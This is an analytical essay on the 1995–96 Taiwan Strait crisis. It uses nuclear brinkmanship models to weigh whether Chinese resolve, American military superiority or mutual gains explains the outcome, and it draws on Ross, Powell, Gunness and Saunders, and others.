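If Kroenig is right, the balance of resolve depends partly on the balance of capability. Which country would have accepted more risk over Taiwan depended partly on how much damage each expected to suffer, and that expectation depended on both countries' forces.

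Superior forces can also work by making disaster worse for the opponent, but this is probably less promising. To lower the weaker state's critical risk from 0.20 to 0.10, the stronger state would have to more than double the weaker state's loss, from −160 to −360. A country that already expects to lose most of its cities may not see much difference between those two losses. Superiority is therefore more likely to matter by protecting the country that has it.

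### Could superiority make nuclear war cheap enough?

People who agree with Jervis can accept this algebra and still argue that no superiority a country could plausibly achieve would reduce its losses enough to matter. In the example, the stronger state has to cut its loss from 90 to below 40, a reduction of about 56 percent, before it becomes the more resolute. The example understates the difficulty because it makes nuclear war only nine times as bad for the stronger state as winning is good. If the loss were 990, the state's critical risk would be 1 percent, and it would have to remove about 96 percent of the loss to overtake an opponent whose critical risk is 20 percent.

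The larger figure seems closer to how American officials have thought. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, wrote that a decision leading to even one bomb on one city would be a "catastrophic blunder". Powell quotes him, along with a calculation by the physicist Steve Fetter that a 20-kiloton bomb on a thinly populated city without civil defence would kill 40,000 people and injure another 40,000. The warhead on China's DF-5A missile was at least 200 times as powerful. If China had twenty such missiles, stopping eighteen would be a remarkable military achievement for the United States, but the other two might still destroy two cities.

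Missile defence is the clearest test of the argument because it is meant to cut the defender's losses. Powell adds it to his model by multiplying the American loss by 1 − e, where e runs from zero for a useless system to one for a perfect one. He finds that when the balance of resolve clearly favours the smaller country, a moderately good defence hardly changes either side's behaviour. The American government becomes noticeably more willing to intervene, and its opponent more willing to back down, only when the defence is very good. The American system was reportedly required to be 95 percent effective against a small attack. Former secretary of defence William Perry thought it might reach 80 to 90 percent on a test range and would do much worse in use.

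In this model, a partial defence also makes the United States press harder, which obscures which side has more resolve and raises the risk of a nuclear attack. Unless the defence is very effective, it even raises the chance that a weapon gets through. This can happen even if Americans know exactly how good their defences are, because they may sensibly accept more danger in return for a better chance of getting their way. Powell finds that the United States is better off on balance, despite the higher risk of losing a city.

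Payne wanted the United States to accept that bargain over Taiwan. He thought the United States would have trouble deterring China as long as possible American losses were out of proportion to American stakes, so he recommended missile defences, along with strong forces in the region, to bring the two closer together. This policy applies the reversal shown in the table, but it relies on the defences working well enough, which Jervis's side doubts.

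That reply is strong when the two critical risks are far apart, but when they are close, a modest advantage could decide the crisis. If the weaker state's critical risk were 0.11 instead of 0.20, the stronger state would only have to cut its loss from 90 to 80 to overtake it. Kroenig's mechanism is therefore sound in theory, and the disagreement is about how large these quantities are, which algebra cannot settle. Those who conclude that superiority cannot matter point to what a single warhead does to a city, while the other side can cite Kroenig's finding that the superior state won more often in past crises.

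### Using force without raising much risk

Schelling's theory largely leaves out ordinary military power. In its simplest version, a crisis only creates danger, and a government chooses only when to back down. Powell (2015), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, observes that military strength plays almost no part in the usual accounts "largely by assumption". In some real crises, leaders have faced a trade-off between power and risk, because using more force improved their chance of winning the fight but also made it more likely to get out of control. Powell's revised model includes this trade-off, and its main result is that a challenger uses less military power when the balance of resolve is more likely to favour the defender. Higher stakes may therefore protect a weaker state from a large attack but still leave it open to smaller ones.

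This gives capability a way to matter that is unrelated to the cost of nuclear war. If the stronger state has a critical risk of 10 percent and its navy can get what it wants with only a 2 percent chance of disaster, acting is worth 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 90, or 8, which is much better than conceding. The state does not need a high critical risk, because the risk of acting is well below 10 percent. The weaker state would still tolerate a 20 percent risk, but that helps only if it can raise the danger above 10 percent. Its greater resolve is of no use if its only available moves are hopeless or would push the danger past 20 percent.

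Similarly, *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that conventional forces can put pressure on a nuclear-armed opponent by threatening a limited military success, as well as by acting as tripwires for a wider war, which some scholars consider the main way they do so. One condition is that the country making the threat has a conventional option that would work without crossing the level of escalation it wants to avoid. This condition is hard to meet because the opponent may see a small operation as the start of a large one. In the model of *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance* (2025), any conventional war between nuclear states might escalate by accident. A low-risk option is therefore rarely safe, but it may be safe enough for a state with a big enough military lead. The American carriers of 1996, which stayed out of the strait, look like such an option.

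### Bluffing and misjudging

The numbers in these examples are far more definite than anything a government knows about its opponent. A government can't observe its opponent's resolve directly, and leaders have good reason to mislead others about their own. In Powell's model, a government does better the more resolute its opponent believes it to be, so an irresolute government gains by sounding resolute, and threats are easy to make. The senior Chinese who spoke to Freeman of sacrificing "entire cities" had reason to do so whether or not they meant it.

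The bank teller likewise could see a glass of clear liquid, but he could not tell whether it was acid or whether the woman would throw it. Since his critical risk was only one in five, she did not have to convince him that she probably would. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, notes that most threats are somewhat implausible because carrying them out would hurt the person who makes them. He lists several ways to make them more credible. A threatener may bind himself so that he cannot back out, or stake something he will forfeit if he does. He may also leave the victim unsure of what a rational person would do in his place. Or he may seem irrational, most convincingly by being irrational. Zhu's 2005 threat might belong in this last group, if it was the kind of calculated madness that the retired American commander suspected.

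Actions are usually better evidence of resolve than words, because acting can expose a government to real risk. But an irresolute government may take the first few steps in the hope that its opponent will give up early, so small steps do not distinguish determined governments from bluffing ones very well. A government may also avoid a step for reasons unrelated to its resolve. Washington, for instance, may have reacted mildly to the first missiles because they had landed in empty sea.

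Governments also tend to believe what they want to believe. Payne expected Chinese leaders to think the American commitment to Taiwan was soft partly because they wanted it to be. Americans could misjudge China in the same way, treating a real warning as a bluff because they would prefer it to be one. If both sides make such mistakes, each may believe that the balance of resolve favours it. Powell's model predicts a crisis in that situation, which is also when the weaker state's higher stakes are least likely to prevent one.

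Historians cannot see resolve any better than the governments could. If they infer it from who gave way in a crisis, the more resolute side wins every time by definition, and no outcome could disprove the theory. A fair test has to estimate each government's stakes and likely losses from evidence other than the outcome, such as what its leaders said in private before the crisis or what they had already sacrificed to defend the same interest.

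## The view that China prevailed because it cared more

After Lee's visit to Cornell, Chinese leaders wanted Washington to commit publicly to opposing independence for Taiwan and to stop admitting Taiwan's leaders. Months of diplomacy got them little. By the end of 1999 they had a public American statement on independence, tighter limits on Taiwanese visitors, and an American president who took their side when Lee provoked them. On this view, Washington made these concessions because the missiles of March 1996 had shown how much China would risk over Taiwan. Weakness cannot explain them, since the US Navy was far stronger than China's throughout.

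The theory of brinkmanship offers this view some support. It predicts that once a government has learned its opponent is more resolute, it will concede early the next time, without a crisis. Washington seems to have done this in 1999, when it quickly moved to restrain Lee.

### Who holds it

Ross writes that many scholars, including John Garver and Arthur Waldron, believe Chinese force coerced the Clinton administration into reversing its Taiwan policy and opposing independence. Waldron, a professor of international relations at the University of Pennsylvania, made a similar claim in *Wishful Thinking on China*, published in the Washington Examiner just before Clinton's 1998 trip to China. He wrote that the administration had made concessions over Taiwan "in response to threats from Beijing". This was a passing remark in an article mostly about the neglect of America's Asian allies, and he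 did not list the concessions. He also warned that putting good relations with Beijing first could make Washington a "hostage of Chinese behavior". If that is what happened, China's threats worked because of what Clinton wanted from China, regardless of which government cared more about Taiwan.

In *Faceoff* (2000), Garver traces the showdown to particular decisions and misperceptions, and warns of a more confrontational period in Chinese-American relations. He weighs the costs of China's exercises as well as the gains. This is consistent with Ross's summary, but it suggests that Garver's position is more qualified than Ross presents it.

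The most confident supporters of this view were in Beijing. Between 1996 and 2000 Ross interviewed civilian and military specialists who advised the Chinese government, and he reports a consensus among Chinese analysts that the confrontation had increased China's influence over American policy towards Taiwan. China's leaders accepted that it had also harmed China, but thought milder measures would not have got Washington's attention. In June 1996 the prime minister, Li Peng, said Americans had "come to realize the importance of China". All of them were assessing their own government's policy, and in some cases perhaps their own advice, so they were not neutral. Li was also speaking before most of the changes in American policy.

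The view combines two claims, that Chinese force changed American policy and that it did so because China would have accepted more risk than the United States. Waldron asserts only the first, that the threats worked. Gunness and Saunders report that Chinese policymakers believed China's resolve was greater, but the American record from 1995 to 1999 is mainly evidence about whether force changed policy and offers much less evidence about why.

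### The assurances of 1995

Less than two weeks after China fired its first missiles, Christopher gave Qian the letter from Clinton. Clinton wrote that the United States opposed independence for Taiwan and did not support "two Chinas", "one China, one Taiwan", or Taiwan's membership of the United Nations. None of this was new. American presidents had given Beijing much the same assurances, also in confidence, since Richard Nixon's visit in 1972. Because the letter was confidential, it also did nothing to discourage Lee's supporters. Qian said afterwards that the "true value of a promise is shown in real action."

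The promise about future visits was new, but it gave China less than the previous practice had. Until May 1995, Washington had kept Taiwan's most senior leader out of the United States for more than 25 years. Christopher now said that visits would be rare and decided case by case, so more could follow, whereas China wanted a ban. Clinton repeated the promise to Jiang in New York on 24 October, saying visits would be "unofficial, private, and rare". The missiles of March 1996 cannot have produced an assurance that China already had in 1995. The missiles of July 1995 might have helped, but Washington had just broken its word to Beijing and had reason to offer some such assurance anyway.

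Washington then became less accommodating. China was pressing for a fourth joint communiqué that would deal with visits and commit the United States to opposing Taiwanese independence. In September the State Department ruled out any communiqué that dealt "in any way, shape, or form with the subject of Taiwan". It told China, in effect, that there would be no summit unless Beijing put the dispute aside. Three months after the first missiles, China was making the concessions. Qian stopped demanding "practical measures" and told Christopher that China would suspend its nuclear energy assistance to Iran, although he had received no American concession on Taiwan. Jiang, who had wanted a state visit with a banquet and military honours, settled for an unofficial meeting.

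### The election of December 1995

Chinese leaders had more reason to be pleased with the election for Taiwan's legislature on 2 December. Their third round of exercises began on 15 November, at the start of the two-week campaign, and included attacks on a mock-up of the island's largest airport. Observers had expected Lee's Nationalists to win easily, but the party kept its majority by only two seats. The New Party, founded two years earlier, gained ground with candidates who strongly criticised Lee's policy towards the mainland. Beijing took the results as proof that its exercises had worked.

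They may have had some effect, since voters who feared war and blamed Lee for provoking China could turn to the New Party. But the pro-independence Democratic Progressive Party also gained seats, and polls from just before and just after 15 November would be much better evidence than the election result. By 2000 the New Party had lost most of its influence, and Chen Shui-bian of the Democratic Progressive Party won the presidency, although he had to drop his support for independence to do so.

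China's exercises had no visible effect on US policy, and the US administration did not comment on them publicly. On 6 January 1996 it approved a transit visa for Taiwan's vice-president, Li Yuan-zu, to stop in Los Angeles on his way to Guatemala. China protested, but on 31 January the administration approved two more visas for Li's journey to Haiti and back, during which he planned to spend three nights in the United States. By then China had held three rounds of tests and exercises, and the United States was still admitting Taiwanese leaders over China's objections.

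### What changed after March 1996

In late March, as the crisis ended, Taiwanese leaders went to Washington to buy weapons, and the administration refused. The United States had sold Taiwan the F-16s in 1992 and delivered two early-warning aircraft in September 1995, during its talks with China. The refusal was not a new policy, because the United States did not stop selling arms to Taiwan. The Pentagon also concluded from the crisis that it needed closer contact with Taiwan's armed forces. The refusal looks like caution at a tense moment, and it is one of the few changes that followed the missiles so quickly that fear of another confrontation is an obvious explanation.

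The limits on transit visas are stronger evidence, because we can compare them with Li's visas of January 1996. A year later a new vice-president, Lien Chan, got a transit visa only after agreeing to do nothing in public. When his spokesman met reporters at Los Angeles airport, the White House made Lien cut the visit short. In September 1997 the administration let Lee, who had given a political speech at Cornell two years earlier, pass through Hawaii, but told him not to make appointments with state officials. Washington was now much stricter about what the visitors could do, though it still had not agreed to a ban.

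Clinton's offer of state visits reversed his 1995 refusal. In Beijing in July 1996, Lake proposed an exchange of summits, and in November Clinton and Jiang agreed to visit each other's countries in 1997 and 1998. The administration also stopped insisting that China leave Taiwan off the agenda. Ross, who interviewed several of the officials involved, reports a widespread feeling in the administration that the confrontation had harmed relations with China and that Washington needed to repair them. Stanley Roth, Clinton's nominee to be the State Department's senior East Asia official, told the Senate in 1997 that letting Lee visit had been a "serious mistake".

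### The three no's

The best-known American concession is the "three no's", a statement that the United States does not support independence for Taiwan, does not support "two Chinas" or "one China, one Taiwan", and does not support Taiwan's membership of international organisations that only sovereign states can join. Clinton gave Jiang these assurances around the time of their Washington summit in October 1997, and American officials then repeated them in public. On 30 June 1998 Clinton stated the policy himself at an open forum in Shanghai, becoming the first American president to say publicly that the United States did not support Taiwan's independence.

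Ross compares Clinton's public statement with the private assurances that presidents had given since 1972, and finds no change in the substance of American policy. The Cato Institute's *Let Taiwan Defend Itself* compares it with the earlier public position, under which Washington had merely not challenged the Chinese belief in one China. By that standard, Clinton had gone much further and had signalled hostility to an independent Taiwan. Both comparisons are fair, but China gained from having the assurances made public. Taiwan's voters and politicians now had reason not to count on American support for independence, and a later president would have to contradict the statement openly.

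The wording, however, had become weaker. In his letter of August 1995, Clinton had said that the United States *opposed* independence, but now he said only that it *did not support* it. A government can decline to support something without trying to prevent it. China therefore got a weaker promise in public than it had already received in private. It also failed to get the promise into an official summit statement in 1997, and in 1998 it got neither a written statement on Taiwan nor a fourth communiqué.

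China made concessions in return for what it did get. In 1997 the administration made gains on arms proliferation and human rights. In 1998 China let Clinton give an unedited speech on Chinese television and agreed that the two countries would not target nuclear weapons at each other. This looks more like ordinary bargaining than surrender to a threat, although the missiles may have made Washington willing to concede more.

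Some of Clinton's critics did not want him to show more resolve. The Cato Institute thought he should have told Chinese leaders that it was not America's place to tell Taiwan whether to choose independence. But it also wanted him to make clear that the United States would stay out of any war between China and Taiwan.

### The pressure on Lee in 1999

In July 1999 Lee described Taiwan's relationship with the mainland as a "special state-to-state relationship". China cancelled a meeting between senior negotiators, held extensive exercises in Fujian and repeatedly sent military aircraft across the midline of the strait. Clinton telephoned Jiang to assure him that the one-China policy still stood. He also postponed a trip to Taiwan by American defence officials to discuss arms sales, and his administration pressed Lee to modify his statement. In September Clinton told Jiang that Lee's statement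 "had made things more difficult for both China and the United States", but he also warned China not to use force.

A commentary published by the Carnegie Endowment (August 1999) called this "appeasement". It said that Lee had only stated the obvious, and that China's threats to retaliate were hardly idle because it had fired missiles off Taiwan's coast in 1996. If that is right, China was still benefiting from those missiles three years later.

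The one-China policy was old, but Washington's readiness to side with Beijing against Lee was a clear departure from its stance in May 1995. The United States had its own reasons for restraining him, though. By 1999 Chinese policymakers took it almost for granted that the United States would intervene if China attacked Taiwan, and the Pentagon was planning for such a war. If Washington expected to have to fight for Taiwan, it had good reason to stop Lee from provoking a war.

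### Fear, repair or a return to the old policy

Many American officials had never wanted the policy that China was trying to reverse. Clinton's National Security Council staff had argued against letting Lee in, but he overruled them because of Congress. When the administration became stricter after March 1996, it was largely returning to what its own experts had recommended. Ross thinks China used force partly to make Clinton accept the political opposition at home that a stricter policy would bring, and he reports that members of Congress became more reluctant to force a president to act on provocative issues. On this account, the missiles changed American policy by helping officials who already agreed with Beijing about Lee's visits, which is much easier than making a determined opponent give up something it values.

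The wish to repair relations is harder to separate from fear, because the missiles had caused some of the damage to them. An official might want a summit both to prevent another crisis and to make progress on trade and arms proliferation. Looking back, officials would probably rather say they were repairing a relationship than admit they were afraid, so interviews cannot settle the question.

White House records from 1996 and 1997 would be better evidence. If officials argued that China would probably use force again unless Washington tightened its visa rules or spoke publicly about independence, that would support the coercion explanation. If they mostly discussed what China would give in return, the concessions were closer to a trade. If they had already drafted stricter visa rules in the summer of 1995, the missiles of March 1996 were not needed to explain those rules. The visas Li received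 in January 1996 are evidence against such an early draft, though Congress may have been the obstacle to stricter rules until then.

Of the American concessions, the refused arms sales and the limits on Lien and Lee are the most likely products of fear, because Ross mentions no Chinese concession in exchange for them. Fear is a less likely explanation for the state visits and the three no's, which came with Chinese concessions. Clinton also made his Shanghai statement more than two years after the last missile.

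Even clear proof of coercion would not show that China succeeded because it cared more. Washington may have given way on visas and public statements because they mattered little to it. If so, a less determined China might have won them too. One test is whether American officials became more convinced after March 1996 that China would fight over Taiwan, and whether they cited that when they recommended concessions. Another is whether Washington conceded as much in any case where China made similar threats over something it cared about less.

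## The view that American military power decided the outcome

The concessions China won after March 1996 were about visas, summits and public statements, all of which Washington could give without losing a ship or an ally. China gained no territory and did not keep Lee out of office, and the United States responded to its missiles by sending two carrier groups to the region. The simple explanation is that Chinese forces could do very little about Taiwan, however much Chinese leaders cared about it, and the Americans, the Taiwanese and the PLA all knew that.

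### The limits of Chinese forces

In the months before Taiwan's presidential election, the PLA threatened to use force through public statements and private channels. According to Gunness and Saunders, American analysts discounted these threats because the PLA could not have carried them out. In January 1996 John Deutch, the director of central intelligence, set up a task force on the crisis, partly because of warnings that Freeman had brought back from Beijing the previous October. The task force's members thought China was preparing a show of force, and the other intelligence agencies agreed. Gunness and Saunders mention only one dissenter, the National Intelligence Officer for Warning, who thought China might be planning to close Taiwan's ports.

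Taiwan's intelligence services reached the same conclusion with little American help. They had two highly placed spies in the PLA's logistics department, who described the plans for the exercises and the political instructions behind them.

The missile launches were therefore less of a free choice than they seemed. Gunness and Saunders describe them as one of the few means of coercion China could use at short notice. An American they interviewed said of the Chinese, "They basically had missiles at their disposal." A more determined government in Beijing would have had the same missiles and too few ships to land an army on Taiwan.

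But China's weakness ruled out only the largest attacks. American analysts were judging China's intentions as well as its strength when they predicted that it would not fire missiles at Taiwan itself or seize one of the small islands near the mainland.

Taiwan's military was less confident about the islands. Its analysts believed they had specific intelligence of a plan to occupy one of them, Dongju. The government strengthened the island garrisons and stocked another island, Wuqiu, with a year's supplies, including water. Taiwanese officials thought they might have to counterattack to retake any island they lost. American analysts thought such an island had too little military value for China to risk seizing it.

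China was capable of landing troops on Dongju, and a landing could have grown into a war that nobody intended. In brinkmanship, a small attack is useful because it creates that danger. China's leaders therefore had at least one way to raise the risk much further, and they didn't use it. They may have been unwilling to run that risk, or they may have thought that firing missiles into the sea would be enough.

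### The carrier decision

By early December 1995, American officials knew the outline of China's plans for March 1996 and began to prepare responses. In late February, General John Shalikashvili, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, briefed Clinton on options that went as far as the possible use of nuclear weapons.

On the evening of 7 March, hours after China had fired the first three missiles, Lake hosted a dinner in Washington for Liu Huaqiu. Christopher and Perry joined them, and Perry delivered the warning. According to Ross, Perry told Liu that missiles "bracketing Taiwan" were "reckless" and "aggressive", and that the United States had "more than enough military capability" to protect its interests in the region and was ready to show it. Lake added that the exercises threatened vital American interests in the western Pacific. The conversation became heated. Liu promised that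 China would not attack, but Gunness and Saunders report that the Americans were unsure whether to believe him. On 9 March China announced that it would also go ahead with live-fire exercises.

Perry had by then decided that the United States needed a show of force of its own, and he proposed sending a carrier group through the Taiwan Strait. Officials from the State Department and the National Security Council wanted something less provocative, and Shalikashvili wanted to keep the carriers farther from the weapons on China's coast. Perry gave way, and at a meeting in his office he, Shalikashvili, Lake, Christopher and Deutch agreed to send two carrier groups to the waters around Taiwan but keep them out of the strait. (Gunness and Saunders date the meeting to 9 March, Ross to 10 March.) Clinton approved the plan.

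The compromise was to send two carriers instead of the one Perry first proposed, but to keep them at a safer distance. Officials thought that two carriers would show more determination than one, and that a smaller deployment would not have impressed China. Porch, in the *Naval War College Review*, called the deployment the most significant naval display in the area since the 1950s.

### A signal at low risk

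Washington could make this display at little risk. More than 100 journalists were aboard the *Independence*, and some broadcast from the ship. Gunness and Saunders take their presence as a sign that the deployment was a political gesture rather than preparation for battle. The cruiser *Bunker Hill*, whose radar could track the Chinese missiles in flight, was also in the area.

The United States reduced the risk further by restraining Taiwan. When a Taiwanese general visited the Pentagon in early 1996, the deputy secretary of defence told him to "not fire the first shot". On 11 March Lake's deputy, Sandy Berger, secretly met Ding Mou-shih, the head of Taiwan's National Security Council, in New York. Berger explained the carrier deployment and asked Taiwan to call off its own planned exercises, which Ding agreed to delay. Washington also stopped signalling once the ships were on their way,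 apart from a boast by Perry that America had the "best damn navy in the world".

The American lead at sea mattered because it reduced the risk of a firm response. Nobody knows how great the danger was in March 1996, but if it was as low as American officials thought, they could have sent the carriers even if they cared much less about Taiwan than Beijing did.

For the same reason, Beijing should have learned little from the carriers about how much Washington would risk in a real war. Yet Ross found that they helped convince Chinese policymakers that Washington would almost certainly intervene in a war over Taiwan, whoever had started the dispute. This may be partly because the deployment gave the United States more at stake. In the Chinese view, Washington had tied its reputation to Taiwan's security in front of all Asia, and would lose more by backing down in a later crisis.

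Military superiority still does not explain why the United States sent carriers when it did, since sending them would have been no riskier in July 1995, before American officials thought their country's reputation was in danger.

The carriers' effect on Taiwan's voters is also hard to judge. Ross thinks the American response cancelled out any help the missiles might have given Lee's opponents, and reports that many people in China believe it influenced the election. But anger at China's attacks on Lee probably helped him too, and would have done so without the carriers.

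### The missiles China did not fire

The best evidence for the view that American power restrained China during the crisis is two missile tests that China apparently planned for a zone east of Taiwan but did not carry out. Ross learned of them from Robert Suettinger, who was responsible for Asia at the National Security Council. Patrick Tyler, the journalist who had reported Freeman's warning, later wrote that China had prepared more than a dozen missiles but fired only four in March. Some of the others may have been spares.

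Ross's two explanations, that the earlier launches had done their work and that the carriers had made China careful, may both be true.

The location of the missiles' target zone favours the second explanation. The missiles would have had to cross Taiwan and land on the same side of the island as the *Independence*. A stray missile could have hit a city or come close to an American ship, and either would have made the crisis far more dangerous.

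The timing gives this view less support, because China's last launch, on 13 March, and its other exercises came after the American announcement. Gunness and Saunders mention a Chinese biography of General Zhang Wannian, who helped to run the exercises, that dates the last launches to 11 March, also after the announcement. The carriers therefore did not frighten China into stopping altogether. China might have continued with the tests it had already shown to be safe while dropping the two that were not, but its leaders might equally have decided that two ports were enough. The carriers had nothing to do with the decision if China cancelled the eastern launches before 10 March, but no Chinese account of it is public.

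Even if the carriers were the reason, they prevented only the last and most provocative part of a programme that China had mostly completed.

### Whether a threat turned the ships back

Joseph Bosco, a former China director at the Pentagon, writes in Taiwan Insight that the Americans gave way. By his account, Beijing threatened the US Navy with a "sea of fire" if it entered the strait, and "Washington turned the ships around." If he is right, China stopped two carrier groups with a threat alone, which would be the strongest evidence in the crisis that a weaker but more determined government can face down a stronger one.

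Bosco gives no source for the claim, and it does not fit the record of the deployment. Perry and his colleagues had ruled out sailing through the strait before the ships were on their way, because they thought it would be too provocative. Chinese leaders also knew how slowly the *Nimitz* was sailing. Gunness and Saunders write that it stayed in the area until Taiwan had voted and the Chinese exercises were over, then returned to the Persian Gulf through the South China Sea. According to one of their Taiwanese sources, Ding had asked for a carrier to stay as a precaution. China may well have made such a threat, but the ships did not have to turn back, because the United States had not planned to send them into the strait.

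Bosco's account of the previous December is also unreliable. He treats the *Nimitz*'s passage through the strait as a deliberate warning, though American officials called it a detour around bad weather. He also says that China's protests about the passage led Chinese officials to ask Joseph Nye whether Washington would defend Taiwan. But Nye was in Beijing in mid-November, about a month before the passage, so it cannot have prompted the question.

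Chinese writers have repeated a similar story, in which Chinese submarines went to sea on 13 March and forced the *Independence* to move another 100 miles from the coast. Ross traces the story to a Chinese-language newspaper in New York and calls it unreliable at best. Every American official he asked denied it. Their denials are weak evidence on their own, because the navy would not want to admit a retreat, but so is the newspaper report.

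There is some truth behind these stories. Shalikashvili had wanted to keep the carriers away from Chinese coastal weapons, so those weapons did affect where the ships went. American planners took them into account from the start and needed no threat from Beijing to do so. China therefore had some influence over the deployment because of what its weapons could do to a ship near the coast.

### China's forces after 1996

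The carriers angered many Chinese. The PLA had shown what it could do, and the Americans had responded at no risk to themselves, which reminded people of the gunboats that foreign powers sent to China in the nineteenth century. Some policymakers were especially bitter because China had promised not to attack.

China's leaders now expected American intervention, so they began preparing for war with the United States. Ross describes a build-up of M-9 missiles in Fujian and a programme to develop cruise missiles. The Chinese specialists he interviewed thought missiles might be China's only means of deterring Taiwan's independence, since the United States could defeat every other conventional weapon China had. In 1996, after the crisis, China also began negotiating with Russia for *Sovremennyi*-class destroyers, which carried the Sunburn anti-ship missile. China wanted these ships partly to make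 Washington hesitate before intervening again.

Gunness and Saunders give the carriers an even larger role, writing that the deployment led China's leaders to increase military budgets. The PLA invested heavily in "antiaccess/area-denial" weapons, meant to keep an enemy's ships and aircraft out of a region or inflict heavy losses on those that operate there. They judged that by 2022 Taiwan would have great difficulty defeating a Chinese attack without American help.

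Ross thinks China might have bought many of the same weapons without the crisis, and that the crisis mainly affected how quickly it bought them, how many it bought and how good they were. In *Strategic Substitution* (2022), the political scientist Fiona Cunningham emphasises a different event, the mistaken American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. She argues that China turned to cyberattacks and other "information-age weapons" after the bombing. The two accounts are compatible if the 1996 crisis led China to prepare for American carriers and the 1999 bombing led it to look for other ways to put pressure on Washington.

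Cunningham's theory explains why a weaker country might choose some weapons over others. *Under the Nuclear Shadow* argues, according to its publisher, that crises with the United States showed China's leaders that their existing forces were inadequate. They wanted leverage, which Cunningham described to The Wire China as the ability to threaten an adversary with pain, risk or damage. China could have threatened to use nuclear weapons first, or built forces able to win a conventional war outright. In a talk at UCLA, she called both slower and less credible than the options China chose, which included cyberattacks, anti-satellite weapons and precise conventional missiles.

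China's leaders hoped to create a risk that a limited conflict would become nuclear, while keeping their own nuclear weapons for retaliation. This resembles Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance", except that China had to buy new weapons before it could make the threat effectively.

It is uncertain whether the policy has worked. In The Observer's *UPenn political science professor discusses China's approach to military conflicts* (2022), Cunningham said that precise conventional missiles had caused China's adversaries the most trouble, but that there was still "significant uncertainty" about whether these weapons would give China the leverage it wanted. She also thought the weapons had made accidental nuclear escalation more likely than Chinese leaders realised when choosing them.

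### Why a determined government still buys weapons

China's leaders paid for decades of military modernisation, including destroyers and anti-ship missiles aimed at American intervention. These programmes suggest that they did not trust their greater resolve over Taiwan to keep the United States out by itself. If it had been enough, China could have relied on its small nuclear force and reminders that it could strike Los Angeles.

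Someone who believes in the power of resolve can reply that weapons make it less dangerous to act on resolve. In 1996 a Chinese government that wanted to challenge the carriers would have had to attack them with inferior forces and probably lose. With better missiles, it could put the carriers in danger from a distance and leave Washington to decide whether Taiwan was worth the risk.

In the earlier example, intervening at a 2 percent risk of disaster was worth 8 to the stronger state, which gains 10 by winning and loses 90 in a disaster. Suppose the weaker state's new missiles raise that risk to 12 percent. Intervening is now worth 0.88 × 10 − 0.12 × 90, or −2, so the stronger state does better to concede. The weaker state would tolerate a risk of up to 20 percent, so it is willing to create one of 12 percent. Neither state's stakes have changed, but the missiles let the weaker state use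 its greater resolve.

The missiles would not help a government that was unwilling to run the risk. If the weaker state would accept a danger of at most 5 percent, its threat to create a danger of 12 percent would be a bluff. Greater resolve and better weapons are therefore more useful together than either is alone.

Chinese statements about the build-up fit this reply fairly well. The Taiwan Insight article quotes a *Guardian* report that the PLA wanted to be able to "sink two carrier fleets", after which its generals believed Washington "would not dare to intervene". The generals were counting on the missiles to frighten the Americans as well as to sink their ships. Gunness and Saunders report that Chinese officers and academics still argue that China's higher stakes would give it an advantage in another crisis over Taiwan. They seem to have kept believing that resolve matters while their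 government was buying the weapons.

The build-up therefore suggests that China's leaders thought they had too few ways to act on their resolve in 1996. It is poor evidence that resolve does not matter. The new forces took years to build, and during the crisis China had to make do with the missiles it already had.

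## The view that both sides won, and whether their stakes were unequal

Ross thinks neither China nor the United States lost in 1996. His view conflicts with the claim that China prevailed because it cared more, which implies that the United States lost, and with the claim that American sea power decided the outcome, which implies that China lost. In his account, China used force to get "tangible policy gains", while the United States used it to protect its reputation. A government can tighten its visa rules without looking less willing to fight, so both could get what they wanted, although the confrontation also hurt them.

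### Two aims that were compatible

By March 1996, Ross writes, China wanted Taiwan's leaders to give up their independence activities, Taiwan's voters to reject independence, and Washington to oppose it more openly. American officials wanted China to settle its dispute with Taiwan peacefully and Asian governments to keep relying on American protection. They did not want Taiwan to declare independence either. Both governments could therefore be satisfied if the United States returned to its stricter policy on Taiwan and everyone still expected it to resist an attack. This was roughly the position in 1994, and Ross thinks both were content to go back to it.

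Suppose, for illustration, that a return to the old policy is a gain of 10 for China and a loss of 2 for the United States, while a secure American reputation is a gain of 10 for the United States and a loss of 2 for China. If both happen, each government gains 8 overall. Someone who noticed only the change of policy might conclude that Chinese resolve had beaten American capability, when the United States had merely given up something it valued at 2. Someone who noticed only the carriers could make the opposite mistake and conclude that American capability had beaten Chinese resolve.

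To test whether resolve can beat capability, we need a dispute in which one side has more resolve, the other has stronger forces, and they cannot both get what they want. The crisis included two small disputes that only one side could win. Perry told Liu Huaqiu that China would be making a serious mistake if it continued the missile tests, and China fired a fourth missile anyway. Beijing wanted Washington to stay out, but Washington sent the carriers. Each government got its way once, at little risk, so we can learn little from either dispute.

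### Whether the crisis was avoidable

Ross calls the confrontation "unnecessary and avoidable". Clinton's advisers had opposed letting Lee into the United States, and after the crisis the White House readily returned to its 1994 policy. It could have kept that policy all along and avoided the missile tests and carrier deployments.

Clinton could certainly have refused Lee in May 1995, though the House of Representatives had voted for the visit by 360 to 0. Beijing may not have been able to repair the damage afterwards by diplomacy alone. It tried for months and got little, and Ross says China used force to make Clinton accept the domestic consequences of changing course. If Clinton would not have accepted them otherwise, the crisis was avoidable before he admitted Lee but perhaps not afterwards. Ross's main point still holds, because the White House would not have resumed its earlier policy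 so readily if it had been determined to change it.

### What each gain cost the other side

Critics can object that each government gained partly by making the other worse off. For example, the crisis left China certain that Washington would intervene. Before it, nobody had known what the United States would do if Taiwan provoked a war by declaring independence, and Ross thinks this doubt had made both Beijing and Taipei careful. The carriers removed much of that doubt. Taiwan became more confident of American protection and harder for Washington to restrain, the opposite of what China had wanted from its missile launches. A few well-informed Chinese began to ask whether China should respond to a declaration of independence with something less damaging to itself than an attack.

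The missiles hurt China in other ways. They made the Pentagon and Congress more interested in missile defence, including cooperation with Taiwan, and left Taiwan's people less willing than ever to consider unification. The United States lost goodwill in China, where the urban public and the elite came to see it as a "semi-enemy".

The objection is right that the aims overlapped. Both governments were trying to influence how safe Taiwan felt, but in opposite directions. Lee's behaviour after the election suggests that neither fully succeeded. He postponed live-fire exercises based on Matsu, an island close to the mainland, and said he had no plans to visit the United States, but he soon resumed his campaign for a seat at the United Nations.

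Each government nevertheless thought its gains outweighed its losses. China's leaders accepted their losses as a necessary trade-off, and American officials believed doing nothing would have left them worse off. Both had reason to defend what they had done, so their satisfaction is weak evidence that both sides won.

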